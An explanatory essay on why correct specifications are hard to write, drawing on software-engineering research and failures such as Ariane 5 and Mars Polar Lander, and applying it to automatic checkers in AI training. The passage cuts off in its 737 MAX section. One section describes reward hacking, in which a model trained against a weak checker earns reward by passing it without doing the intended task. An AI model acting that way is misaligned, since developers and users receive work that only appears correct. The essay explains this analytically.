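# Why correct specifications are hard to write: the evidence from software engineering and what it predicts for training AI

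## What is a specification, and how can one be wrong?

In software engineering, a specification is a written statement of what a system must do. It can be prose, tests, conditions inside a program or formulas in logic. Programmers build to it and testers check the result against it. If the specification is wrong, both can do their work well and still deliver a system that is harmful or useless. Software engineers have studied such cases for about fifty years. The subject now matters to AI developers too, because they train models by rewarding any output that passes an automatic check, and that check is a specification in the same sense.

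Forms of specification differ in how much of a program's behaviour they specify. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, arranges them on a scale that starts with tests, each of which gives the expected output for one chosen input. A contract covers more. It is a set of conditions written into the program, which the computer can check each time the code runs: preconditions (what a caller must supply), postconditions (what the code must deliver) and invariants (what must always hold). In a language such as Dafny, which comes with an automatic proof tool, the conditions can cover every possible input, and a successful proof applies to all of those inputs. But the proof shows only that the code meets the conditions somebody wrote.

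### The world and the machine

Everyday speech uses "requirement" and "specification" for the same thing, but the software researcher Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguished them by where the things they describe happen. A requirement is a condition that people want to be true in the world once the system is in use. For example, the customer for a lift wants the car to come to the floor where somebody pressed the button. The program can't move the car directly, but it can switch a motor on or off and read a sensor at each floor. A specification, in Jackson's sense, describes only events like these, which the machine and the world share. The implementation is the program written to meet the specification.

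A car handbrake illustrates the difference between a requirement and a specification. *From Worlds to Machines*, by van Lamsweerde, gives this example, building on Jackson's work. The requirement is that the handbrake must release when the engine speed physically rises. The specification is that the variable handBrakeCtrl must be "off" whenever the variable motor.Regime is "up". A sensor links the engine speed to motor.Regime, and an actuator links handBrakeCtrl to the handbrake, so meeting the specification ensures the requirement only if both devices work.

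Jackson and his collaborator Pamela Zave, of AT&T Bell Laboratories, put the connection into one line:

K, S ⊢ R

K is domain knowledge, meaning what is true of the world however the machine behaves. S is the specification and R the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so anyone who accepts K and S can deduce R from them alone. (Jackson wrote E, for environment, instead of K, and others write D.) An environment assumption is an item of K that the specification takes for granted about hardware, users, networks or other software. Some of these assumptions are as reliable as the laws of physics. Others are guesses, such as van Lamsweerde's example that nobody uses a handbrake below −50 degrees, or hopes about how people will behave, such as that a driver who wants to start will press the accelerator.

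Zave dates the mature form of the framework to a January 1997 paper, "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", which is also the source of the definitions on the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page for students. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) gives the fullest small example, working from what a zoo wants from a coin-operated turnstile at its entrance to what the software must do.

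The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins (Enter ≤ Coin). This cannot serve as a specification, because the turnstile sends no signal when a visitor has finished entering, and no program can make people insert coins. The software does receive a signal when a visitor pushes the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the mechanism. Jackson and Zave therefore used two facts about turnstiles. The first is that every entry follows a push, and the next push cannot happen until the previous visitor is through, so Enter ≤ Push. The second is that nobody can push while the turnstile is locked. The software therefore has to keep Push ≤ Coin by locking the turnstile whenever the two counts are equal. Since Enter ≤ Push ≤ Coin, the zoo's requirement is met.

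K also includes a guarantee about timing. Hydraulic damping ensures that at least 750 milliseconds pass between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before another push, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the turnstile. If the damper wears out and the interval shrinks, a second visitor may get in free, even though the program still meets its specification.

The zoo also wants anybody who has paid to be able to enter. No turnstile can guarantee this, since a police cordon or a slow queue might keep a paying visitor out. Jackson and Zave therefore settled for a weaker requirement, that the machine will not itself prevent a paying visitor from entering.

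### Where the error can sit

Even if the program satisfies S, K can be false, S can be too weak to guarantee R, or R can differ from what people wanted.

A false K is the hardest error to notice from inside the project, because the deduction is valid. *A reference model for requirements engineering*, a set of lecture slides by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), gives the example of an aircraft that overshot a runway. The requirement was that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if and only if the plane is moving on the runway. The designers assumed that a plane is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning, and that the wheel sensors send pulses exactly when the wheels are turning. From these assumptions they derived the specification that reverse thrust is allowed if and only if pulses arrive. The derivation was valid, but the runway was wet and the wheels slid over the water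 without turning, so the sensors sent no pulses and the avionics blocked the pilot's command.

An assumption can also be true in one building and false in another. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, describes a door that should admit only authorised people and opens on a valid password. This works if they remember their passwords and keep them private, as office staff more or less do. In a care home whose residents forget their passwords and share them, the same correct software also admits unauthorised people. Jackson adds that K has to describe the world as it will be after the machine is installed, when people's habits will have changed in ways that are hard to predict.

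In other cases S does not guarantee R even if every assumption holds. In an example from Godfrey and colleagues, the gate at a level crossing must be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to lower the gate when an approaching train is 200 metres away. If the gate takes 10 seconds to come down, this works for trains slower than 20 metres per second. Suppose the engineers know that trains on this line run at 30 metres per second. Then the gate needs 300 metres of warning, so the specification is wrong.

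One contributing cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant could be classed as either of these two kinds of error. In Jackson's account, an indicator on the control panel showed a valve as shut when it was open. The operators needed to know the valve's position, but the indicator showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved it. One can say that the specification missed its requirement, or that the designers falsely assumed that the valve always follows the current. Jackson himself blames the lack of a written definition of what "valve shut" referred to in the physical plant.

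The border is easy to cross because there are several ways to repair a failed deduction. Godfrey and colleagues list three: strengthening the specification, assuming more about the world, and weakening the requirement. Their example is a traffic light that never shows green in both directions. This alone does not prevent collisions, but on paper it does if we also assume that drivers obey the law and cars work. The alternative they offer, half in jest, is steel walls that rise out of the road on red. Writing down an assumption is easy and walls are expensive, so it is always tempting to put the difficulty into K, where no test of the software will find it.

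Last, R may be wrong. Van Lamsweerde mentions in passing that a car's engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts. Under his requirement for the handbrake, starting the air conditioner in a parked car would therefore release the brake. The sensor and software work, and R follows from K and S, but R uses rising engine speed as a stand-in for the driver's intention to drive off. Ambiguous words cause similar problems. Lahiri's example is the instruction to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one reader returns [1, 2, 3, 4] and another returns [1, 3, 4], and both results satisfy the instruction.

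Engineers accordingly distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that the specification is what people wanted. Easterbrook divides verification into whether the program satisfies S and whether S satisfies R if K holds. He divides validation into whether the developers found all the relevant requirements and whether they found all the relevant facts about the world. Given a precise enough specification, a computer could in principle decide whether the program satisfies S. No computer can settle the validation questions, because they involve a comparison with the world or with somebody's intention. In *IronSpec*, a system for testing formal specifications, Goldweber, Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can prove a specification correct and that matching it to a developer's intent will always be a matter of best effort. Lahiri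 writes that the user is the only independent source of right answers against which to check a specification.

### Sorting a list

Goldweber and colleagues use a very small program to show how a specification can be wrong even when it depends on almost nothing outside the program. The program takes a list of whole numbers and returns it in ascending order. Newcomers to verification typically write one postcondition, that each item in the output is less than or equal to the next.

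Even a program that always returns an empty list satisfies this plausible postcondition, because an empty list has no neighbouring items to be out of order. The proof tool will certify that program for every possible input. It would also accept a program that returns [1, 42, 100] when given [1, 6, 7, 2], because the postcondition does not require any relation between input and output. This specification is too weak, meaning that it accepts some wrong behaviour.

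The fix is to add another postcondition, that the output contains the same items as the input, each the same number of times. The only acceptable output for [1, 6, 7, 2] is then [1, 2, 6, 7]. Without the words "the same number of times", a program could return [2, 5] for [2, 2, 5].

Suppose the author writes instead that the output equals the input. A hurried reader may not notice that equality between lists takes order into account. For [1, 6, 7, 2], the output would have to be [1, 6, 7, 2] and also be in ascending order, which is impossible. Only lists that are already sorted can meet both conditions. The specification is too strong, meaning that it rejects some correct behaviour, in this case the behaviour of every correct sorting program. If the author keeps "equals the input" but forgets the condition about order, the specification is both too weak and too strong, because it accepts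 a program that returns every list unchanged and rejects one that sorts them.

A specification that is too strong makes the proof fail, so the programmer looks for the cause, though she may spend days searching the code before she suspects the specification. When the specification is too weak, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to look. Lahiri describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the common elements of two lists. It required every item in the result to appear in both inputs and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty list satisfies it because it doesn't require the common items to appear in the result. Changing one "only if" to "if and only if" fixed it.

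A vacuous specification is satisfied whatever the system does, usually because it applies only under a condition that can never hold. For example, every program satisfies "If the list has fewer than zero items, return it in ascending order." The condition on ascending order was too weak but not vacuous, since a program that returns [7, 2] breaks it. Vacuous conditions in real code are harder to spot. Goldweber and colleagues cite one that helped hide a double-spending flaw in a verified financial contract, one of several specification errors that researchers have found in formally verified systems.

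Tests have the same faults. A test that feeds in [1, 6, 7, 2] and expects [1, 2, 6, 7] passes any program that sorts, but also one that always returns [1, 2, 6, 7]. A test for finding the elements two lists have in common that expects exactly [2, 3] fails a program that returns [3, 2], though the author may not have cared about the order.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

AI developers use specifications of this kind to train models. A language model is a program that produces text, and its behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model a task, such as writing a sorting function, and collects many attempts. A checker determines which attempts count as correct. The checker may be a test suite, another program, a proof checker, or a second model that grades answers against a rubric, which is a list of written criteria.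 Its result becomes a number called the reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm adjusts the model's values to make attempts like those that passed more likely, and the process repeats over many tasks.

Nobody reads most of the model's attempts, so the developer's intentions reach it only through the checker's verdicts. For the purposes of training, the checker is therefore the specification. R is still what the developer wants, such as code that works for its users. S is the condition for a pass, and K includes assumptions like "the inputs in the tests resemble real ones" and "the program under test cannot alter the tests".

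If the checker for the sorting task looks only at ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list earns full reward. This is a false accept, where the checker passes a wrong output, and training then makes that output more common. If the checker requires the output to equal the input, a correct sorting function earns no reward. This is a false reject, where the checker fails a right output, and training then steers the model away from a correct solution. Specifications that are too weak produce false accepts, and those that are too strong produce false rejects. A model grader that misapplies a sound rubric can produce either.

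A human programmer given the one-line sorting specification would not write a program that returns an empty list. She knows what sorting is for, so she would either fill the gap without comment or ask about it. She is a cooperative reader, an implementer who uses knowledge of the author's purpose to fill in what the specification leaves out. Reinforcement learning is an optimizer, a process that searches for whatever scores well on the specification as written. When a model earns reward by satisfying the checker without doing what the checker's author intended, researchers call it reward hacking. How often a faulty checker leads to reward hacking is an empirical question.

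Sorting is also an easy case, because two short conditions specify it completely. But developers also train models on open-ended tasks, such as writing a research report or making a large software change. These tasks have many acceptable results, and any checker can test only part of what makes a result correct.

What experience with software specifications predicts for such checkers depends partly on whether the people who write checkers omit and misstate the same things as the people who write specifications. It also depends on the reader. Most of the software record comes from specifications that cooperative readers implemented, and the errors those readers corrected without reporting probably never reached the defect counts.

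## How many software defects come from requirements, and what do they cost?

Researchers have tried to measure how often requirements go wrong by assigning each of a project's bug reports to a cause. They attribute from about 5% to almost half of the reports to requirements. Much of this variation comes from differences in what they counted.

### Two counts, at IBM and AT&T

*An analysis of errors and their causes in system programs* (Endres, 1975) classifies the errors IBM found while testing DOS/VS, an operating system of about 190,000 instructions. According to Ghinda's summary, *Bugs, errors and causes from an 1975 paper*, testers reported 740 problems, of which Endres classed 432 as program errors. He put almost half of the errors in a broad category that covers understanding the problem, communicating it, and knowing the available ways to solve it.

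Endres's heading covers more than requirements errors. It would also include errors by a programmer who knew exactly what the operating system had to do but didn't know a suitable method for doing it. In a later retelling of the figure, Ghinda concludes that half of all errors are "not caused by code", which goes well beyond what Endres's heading supports.

Victor Basili and Barry Perricone published another count of faults in 1984, from a medium-sized system during development. The largest class, at 39%, was interface faults, which arise where one part of a program passes data or control to another. Dewayne Perry and a colleague, Evangelist, put 68% of the faults in a large real-time system in that class. Neither figure shows how many faults came from requirements, since an interface fault can come from a missing specification or from a programmer ignoring a clear one.

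The most useful count comes from Perry and Stieg's *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System* (1992). They studied one release of an AT&T system with over a million lines of code, 15–20% of them new. For every problem report from the testing phases, they sent a questionnaire to whoever was responsible for the report when it was closed, and about 68% came back. Respondents traced 4.9% of the reports to the requirements phase, 10.6% to design and 18.2% to coding. Most of the rest were duplicates, faults in the testing equipment, or reports of problems that turned out not to exist.

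So the share for requirements is 4.9% of everything anyone reported, but about 15% of the faults that arose in requirements, design or coding. A second questionnaire, on the design and coding faults alone, makes the share larger again. Perry and Stieg asked what lay behind each fault. Respondents blamed missing requirements for 5.4% and ambiguous requirements for 2.0%. They blamed missing design specifications, which tell a programmer what a unit of code must do, for 25.2%, and ambiguous ones for 9.8%. Combining the two questionnaires gives four different answers from one set of bug reports:

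| What counts as a requirements or specification fault | Share |
|---|---|
| Faults from the requirements phase, among all reports | 4.9% |
| The same faults, among those from requirements, design and coding | about 15% |
| Plus design and coding faults that respondents blamed on missing or ambiguous requirements | about 21% |
| Plus design and coding faults that respondents blamed on missing or ambiguous design specifications | about 51% |

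Of these figures, Perry and Stieg report only the 4.9%. The other rows are calculated from their percentages, and the last two assume that the answers to the second questionnaire are typical of all design and coding faults. They may not be, because about a third of the questionnaires were not returned and respondents gave no underlying cause for a fifth of the faults.

The bottom row is close to Endres's "almost half" and is similarly broad. The 21% figure is a better measure of how often a project records the customer's needs badly, while 51% is a better measure of how often one person fails to tell another precisely what a piece of software should do. Writing automatic checkers for AI training is closer to the second case, because the writer turns a rough intention into an exact condition for one task.

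### Who classifies, and when

At AT&T, systems engineers wrote the requirements and developers did the design and coding. The people classifying the faults answered one to nine months after the repair, and management did not allow Perry and Stieg to check any answer. Developers had some reason to blame another department's requirements rather than their own code, but nobody knows how large this bias was.

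The list of answers also had no option for a requirement that was complete, clear and wrong. Respondents could report that a requirement was missing or ambiguous, but any case of a wrong one went under another heading or under "other".

The share of defects attributed to requirements is probably too low, because AT&T tracked problems only from the testing phases onward. Its engineers settled earlier problems informally, so if a designer noticed a gap in the requirements and asked about it, the data did not include it. Testing also can't reveal a mistaken requirement if the testers share the mistake. They will confirm that the system meets the requirement, and the customer will discover the problem later.

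Another 15.9% of the reports came from users who had misunderstood what the system was meant to do. Perry and Stieg classed these as "no problems" and attributed them largely to informal and out-of-date documentation. These reports might reasonably count as specification failures too, but the rows above don't include them.

Assigning each defect a single origin is somewhat artificial. Cramer (2022), in *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*, reviews a 1991 paper in which Nakajo analysed about 700 errors in four commercial measuring and control products. Nakajo traced a chain from poor management to flaws in the way people worked, then to a human mistake, a fault in the program and finally a failure. An analyst who can name only one cause must pick one link in such a chain, and two careful analysts can pick different links.

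### What kinds of mistake lie behind bad requirements

Counts by project phase show little about what people did wrong. To classify those mistakes, Walia and Carver (2009), in *A systematic literature review to identify and classify software requirement errors*, reviewed 149 papers selected from over 25,000 search results, 108 from software engineering and 41 from psychology. They distinguish an error, which is a mistake in someone's thinking, from a fault, which is the resulting flaw in a document or program, and a failure, which is the incorrect behaviour a user sees. Most earlier work had classified faults, but Walia and Carver sorted errors into fourteen classes in three groups.

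| Group | Classes of error | One of their examples |
|---|---|---|
| People | Communication; participation; knowledge of the field; knowledge of the specific application; carrying out the process; other lapses of human cognition | The customer does not mention that up to four analysts will use a loan system at once, so the requirements assume one user |
| Process | Choice of method; management; gathering requirements; analysing them; tracing them to a need | Nobody works out what should happen if several transactions involve the same loan, so the requirements leave it undefined |
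| Documentation | Organisation; lack of a standard format; writing the specification | The author knows that loans above $275,000 differ from smaller ones, but writes down the same rules for both |

The distinction between errors and faults matters in practice because quite different errors can cause the same fault. In another of the loan examples, the requirements cover only fixed-rate loans because the lender who wanted adjustable rates took no part in writing them. The document is missing a function, as it was in the case of the four analysts. Asking the customer more questions might have fixed the analysts' document, but it would not have fixed this one, because the project had left out the person with the answer.

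Other errors produce an incorrect requirement instead of omitting one. In an ambulance dispatch system, for example, the requirement's author misunderstands the order of events and has the system update an ambulance's status after dispatch instead of before. For a short time, the system can send the same ambulance to two emergencies.

Walia and Carver's taxonomy lists kinds of errors but doesn't include how often each occurs. They took the classes from other researchers' reports and wrote the examples themselves. They tested the taxonomy's usefulness in three experiments at Mississippi State University. In the one with a control group, all participants inspected a requirements document twice. Those who used the taxonomy to work out which errors lay behind the faults they found the first time did significantly better on the second inspection than those who just looked again. The participants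 were students, so it's unclear how much the taxonomy would help experienced engineers.

Perry and Stieg's figures are more informative about frequency. Their respondents blamed missing information more than two and a half times as often as ambiguous information, both for requirements (5.4% against 2.0%) and for design specifications (25.2% against 9.8%). Omissions usually make a specification too weak rather than too strong.

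### The hundredfold cost of late repair

Many software engineers believe that a requirements error costs about 100 times more to fix after delivery than at the start. The reasoning is plausible. Once a project has built on a sentence in its requirements document, changing that sentence may mean changing hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and a good deal of documentation.

The numbers go back to Barry Boehm, who first reported in 1976 that defects cost more to fix the later they are found. He gave the best-known version in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*, where he drew a curve through data on large systems from IBM, GTE, Bell Labs and TRW, the aerospace company where he worked. For the larger projects, the curve rises about a hundredfold before the software is delivered. Boehm reported a much flatter curve for small projects. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve* (Menzies,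 Nichols and colleagues, 2016) re-examines this evidence. The data points were never published, and for two of the four sources it is unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

The figure then spread mostly by citation. In 2001 Boehm and Basili put it first in a list of ten findings for reducing software defects. Menzies and colleagues traced four popular works, with over 14,500 citations between them, back to Boehm's 1981 book. They also examined a 2004 NASA paper by Stecklein and colleagues, which tabulated nine sets of figures as the results of "studies". Only Boehm's set was based on data from multiple projects. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise and one was an extrapolation from a single project's defect counts. The source for another was missing from the bibliography. The steepest set, which rose from 1 to 1,000, gave no source.

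The software developer Laurent Bossavit had made a similar complaint in his book *The Leprechauns of Software Engineering*. One widely copied version of the curve credits the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute", which sounds like a research centre. The credit traces back to IBM training course notes from 1981, with no published data behind them.

Independent evidence on whether late fixes cost much more is mixed. Engineers from Toshiba and IBM told a workshop that late fixes on large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much as early ones, but supplied no raw data. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late.

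### What the 171 projects showed

Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. All of them used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their time in minutes, inspect one another's documents and code, and have a trained coach who checks the data. The logs record the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers grouped defects by the phase that introduced them and compared how long repairs took in each later phase, including the time to find the problem, fix it and check the fix.

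They found no general effect of delay. Coding defects took a median of 10 minutes to resolve in code review and 13 in system test. Defects from the requirements phase are the most relevant here:

| Phase in which developers removed the defect | Median minutes | 90th percentile, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
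| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The table shows nothing close to a factor of 100, but the last two rows are two to three times as high as the rest. The statistical tests could not distinguish that rise from noise because repair times vary enormously. In system test, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 108 minutes, over four times the median. With this much variation, failing to detect a difference is weak evidence that none exists. Menzies and colleagues also used a demanding definition of the effect, which required a later phase to cost more than all the earlier phases combined. Their result is strong evidence against a large, universal effect, but much weaker evidence against a doubling.

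The projects were also unlike Boehm's. The median team had six people and the median project lasted 61 days. The teams removed 44% of their defects before coding began, so they may have avoided the problem by catching errors early. Menzies and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their result holds for projects run in other ways. More importantly, the data stop at delivery. The paper reports a combination of phases only if it has at least 30 defects, and none of its rows for requirements defects reaches acceptance testing, where users first try the system. The test therefore includes almost no examples of the most expensive case in the folklore, in which the customer discovers that the system does the wrong thing.

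All such comparisons, including Boehm's, also have the problem that defects found late differ from those found early. If inspections catch the easy defects, the remaining ones will take longer to fix on average, even if delay doesn't make any defect harder to fix. Measuring the effect of delay would require comparing similar defects found at different times.

On large systems, fixing a mistake late can cost much more than fixing it early, particularly if other work depends on it, but the ratio varies between projects. The figure of "100 times" is the top of a curve that Boehm drew for large projects in the 1970s.

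Requirements faults may also cost more for reasons that have little to do with delay. Perry and Stieg estimated repair times from the ranges that respondents ticked. Their weights imply an average of about seven days for a design or coding fault caused by a missing requirement, against about four days when the respondent named no cause. Faults caused by ambiguous requirements average about nine days, but they make up only 2% of the faults, and the percentages printed for them add up to only 85. These differences are only factors of about two.

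### What practitioners blame

Defect counts cover only projects that got as far as testing. For projects that failed outright, most of the evidence is opinion. The most systematic attempt to collect it is the NaPiRE ("Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering") surveys, which Daniel Méndez Fernández and Stefan Wagner started in Germany in 2012. In a later round, people from 228 companies in ten countries picked the worst problems from a prepared list and marked the ones that had led to a failed project. Nearly half picked incomplete or hidden requirements, the most common choice. Poor communication with the customer came next, followed by requirements that kept changing. All three were also among the problems that respondents most often blamed for failure.

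The survey agrees with Perry and Stieg that omissions are important, and it covers many more companies. But respondents could choose only among requirements problems, so the results can't show how often projects fail for other reasons, such as bad management or weak design. Nobody checked the answers against project records.

There is good reason for such a check. Menzies and colleagues cite a survey of 564 Microsoft developers in which Devanbu and colleagues found strong beliefs that came mainly from personal experience and did not necessarily match the evidence from the developers' own projects. Menzies and colleagues also ran a small survey in which practitioners rated eleven supposed laws of software engineering. The practitioners agreed most with the claim that requirements errors are the most expensive to fix in production. Only 16 people rated this claim, but it is the same one that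 the data from 171 projects did not support in its general form.

The CHAOS reports of the Standish Group, an American consultancy, are much weaker evidence than NaPiRE, though people quote them more often. In the first report, from 1994, incomplete requirements were the reason executives gave most often for cancelled projects, with 13.1% of the answers. Standish has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how it chose its respondents or classified their projects. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold pointed out in 2006 that the report's average cost overrun, 189%, was several times what other surveys of the period had found.

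Standish's definition of success is also a problem. It counted a project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with all the features in the original plan. In 2010 Laurenz Eveleens and Chris Verhoef objected that this mainly measures how good the first estimates were. The definition is especially unsuitable for studying requirements, because a team that builds the wrong thing on schedule counts as a success, while a team that discovers the mistake and changes the plan does not.

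### The range

The counts by Endres and by Perry and Stieg remain the better evidence, because they start from individual defects in a known system. If only faults that developers traced to the requirements phase count, the share is about 5% of all problem reports and about 15% of the faults that came from requirements, design or coding. Adding the coding and design faults that developers blamed on missing or ambiguous requirements raises the share to about 20%. If every failure to specify or understand the task counts, it is about half. Both systems were large pieces of infrastructure from 1992 or earlier. Both counts relied on defects found in testing, so the share could well be higher among the errors that customers found.

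## What requirements flaws lay behind spacecraft and other safety-critical failures?

Perry and Stieg's count of AT&T's bug reports gives a trivial bug the same weight as one that could bring down the system, so it can't show whether requirements errors are more common among dangerous bugs. Robyn Lutz, a software engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs planetary missions, looked for such a difference in a 1993 paper on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft.

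### Dangerous errors on Voyager and Galileo

Lutz studied 387 software errors that engineers found on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft during integration and system testing, when they ran the parts of each spacecraft together. She counted 209 as safety-related (87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo), meaning that they could have had significant or catastrophic effects. According to The Morning Paper's *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems*, a summary of her paper, for each error she asked what was wrong in the program, what human mistake caused it, and what weakness in the project made that mistake likely.

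About half of the safety-related errors (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were in functions that existed but behaved wrongly. In others, the software omitted a necessary operation, often a check that incoming data were plausible, or had a wrong value in a condition or limit. Errors in conditions or limits were more likely to be safety-related (73%, compared with 54% of all 387 errors). The rest were interface faults, where the software interacted wrongly with another part of the spacecraft.

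Most of the safety-related interface faults came from poor communication between teams, often between the software developers and the systems engineers, who were responsible for how the parts worked together. In the other groups of faults, the main mistake was failing to recognise or understand a requirement. In nearly half of those cases, nobody had identified the requirement. Errors without safety consequences came more often from the design phase.

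This suggests that requirements account for a larger share of the more serious defects, but seriousness may not be the reason. Code that fires thrusters or recovers from a failed component depends heavily on hardware and timing, which makes it hard to write complete requirements for it. Errors in that same code can also destroy a spacecraft. Lutz's data can't separate the two explanations because both of her projects were planetary missions from one laboratory.

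### Requirements that engineers discovered in flight

Lutz and Inés Carmen Mikulski, also of JPL, later studied spacecraft that had already launched. Operators at JPL file a report whenever a spacecraft does something unexpected, even if nothing is broken. *Operational Anomalies as a Cause of Safety-Critical Requirements Evolution*, their first study, covers the 189 most critical reports from seven missions. Forty-four of these concerned onboard software. Engineers resolved 15 of the 44 by changing only the code and nine by changing the design logic, but they had to add a new requirement for 11. Most of the other nine were unclassified or were repairs to earlier patches.

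All 11 new requirements covered situations that the old requirements had left out, and none corrected an old requirement that was wrong. Seven dealt with rare events, such as a cloud of debris that temporarily blinded one spacecraft, which then had difficulty working out its position. Four made up for hardware that had failed or did not perform as expected, such as a damaged solar panel that could not unfold as planned.

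Lutz and Mikulski concluded from the results that working through possible failures before launch is valuable. But they found it hard to see how better requirements work could have prevented these particular cases, since the missing requirements involved "subtle, rare, or unexpected circumstances".

Their next paper, *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, compared the same 189 reports with 326 from the testing of the Mars Exploration Rovers. It also included cases where the software met its requirements but surprised the people using it.

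| What the engineers found, and what they did | Rover testing (326 reports) | Flight (189 critical reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing requirement; changed the software | 35 | 11 |
| Missing requirement; changed the operators' procedures | 3 | 7 |
| Misunderstood requirement; improved the documentation | 5 | 3 |
| Misunderstood requirement; changed nothing | 22 | 4 |
| Total | 65 | 25 |

One misunderstanding arose because "deploy" meant closing an instrument's cover and "stow" meant opening it. In another, a tester sent commands to a component that was switched off and expected it to reject them. The component carried them out when it restarted. This was the required behaviour, but an operator who made the same assumption in flight could have caused serious trouble.

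*Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) extended the rover data to 463 reports. Missing or incomplete requirements accounted for 46 of the 218 problems with flight software (21%), close to the 25% (11 of 44) for the missions in flight. The 25% figure leaves out the worst outcomes, because engineers can add a requirement only if the spacecraft survives long enough to receive new software. Two of the seven missions, Mars Climate Orbiter and Mars Polar Lander, ended in 1999 with the loss of the spacecraft.

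### Mars Polar Lander

The Polar Lander disappeared on 3 December 1999 during its descent to Mars. JPL appointed a review board, which reported in March 2000. According to the board, the lander's three legs stayed folded during the flight and swung out about 1,500 metres above the ground. Each leg had a magnetic sensor that signalled contact with the surface. The software had to stop the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.

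Engineers knew from tests that the sensors could also give a brief false signal when the legs swung out. The requirements for the whole spacecraft therefore prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. The requirements did not mention the false signal or give any other reason for the rule. The same passage required the software to start reading the sensors much earlier, to keep the processor load constant.

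When engineers turned this passage into more detailed requirements for the software, they kept the instruction to read the sensors early but dropped the ban on using those readings early. The code read each sensor 100 times a second and recorded a touchdown if any sensor gave two positive readings in a row. A false signal could easily last that long. At 40 metres the software began to act on this record. If the record already contained a touchdown, the software would have shut down the engines at once, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4.

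The tests did not reveal the problem. The team tested the code against the software requirements, which didn't mention false signals. They also ran a test in which the legs swung out, but the sensors were wired incorrectly. After correcting the wiring, they repeated the touchdown part of the test but not the part in which the legs swung out.

The programmers read their requirements in good faith and knew that the engines should run until the lander reached the ground. This knowledge didn't help them, because the software requirements didn't describe a quirk of one sensor. If the spacecraft requirements had given the reason for the 12-metre rule, whoever wrote the software requirements would have been more likely to notice that it mattered.

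The board could only call this the most probable cause. To save money, the project had not equipped the lander to send data during its descent, so several other explanations remained possible.

### Ariane 5, flight 501

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The project had reused this unit and most of its software from the successful Ariane 4.

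The software included a function that aligned the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight, so that a brief halt late in the countdown would not force the crew to repeat an alignment lasting 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 did not need this, but the function stayed in its software.

During the flight, the function converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The programmers had identified seven conversions that could overflow in this way. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They reasoned that those three values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety, which was true of Ariane 4. Ariane 5 followed a different path and gained horizontal speed about five times as fast, so the number became too large and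 the conversion failed.

The specification required the unit to report a failure and shut down its processor after such an error. This rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, because a backup unit can take over. But the backup ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the rocket's main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket turned sharply, and the force of the air tore it apart.

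The board attributed the loss to "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". In Jackson's framework, K had changed and nobody had rechecked the deduction. Rechecking it from the documents would have been difficult because the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's requirements. The full simulations before launch couldn't reveal the error because the engineers had replaced the real inertial reference systems with simulated ones.

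In 1997 Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that a written precondition on the conversion, stating the largest value it could accept, would have warned the engineers who reused the code. Ken Garlington, an engineer at Lockheed Martin, replied that a precondition helps only if somebody checks it against the right data, which the project had not supplied. His objection is strong, because even with the assumption about speed written down, somebody would still have had to compare it with a trajectory that the specification left out.

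### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). If a sensor showed too high an angle while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to lower the nose.

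Indonesian investigators described how the design of MCAS changed during development. At first it worked only at high speed, required a second trigger besides the angle of attack, and could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, removed the second trigger and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it, and it used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

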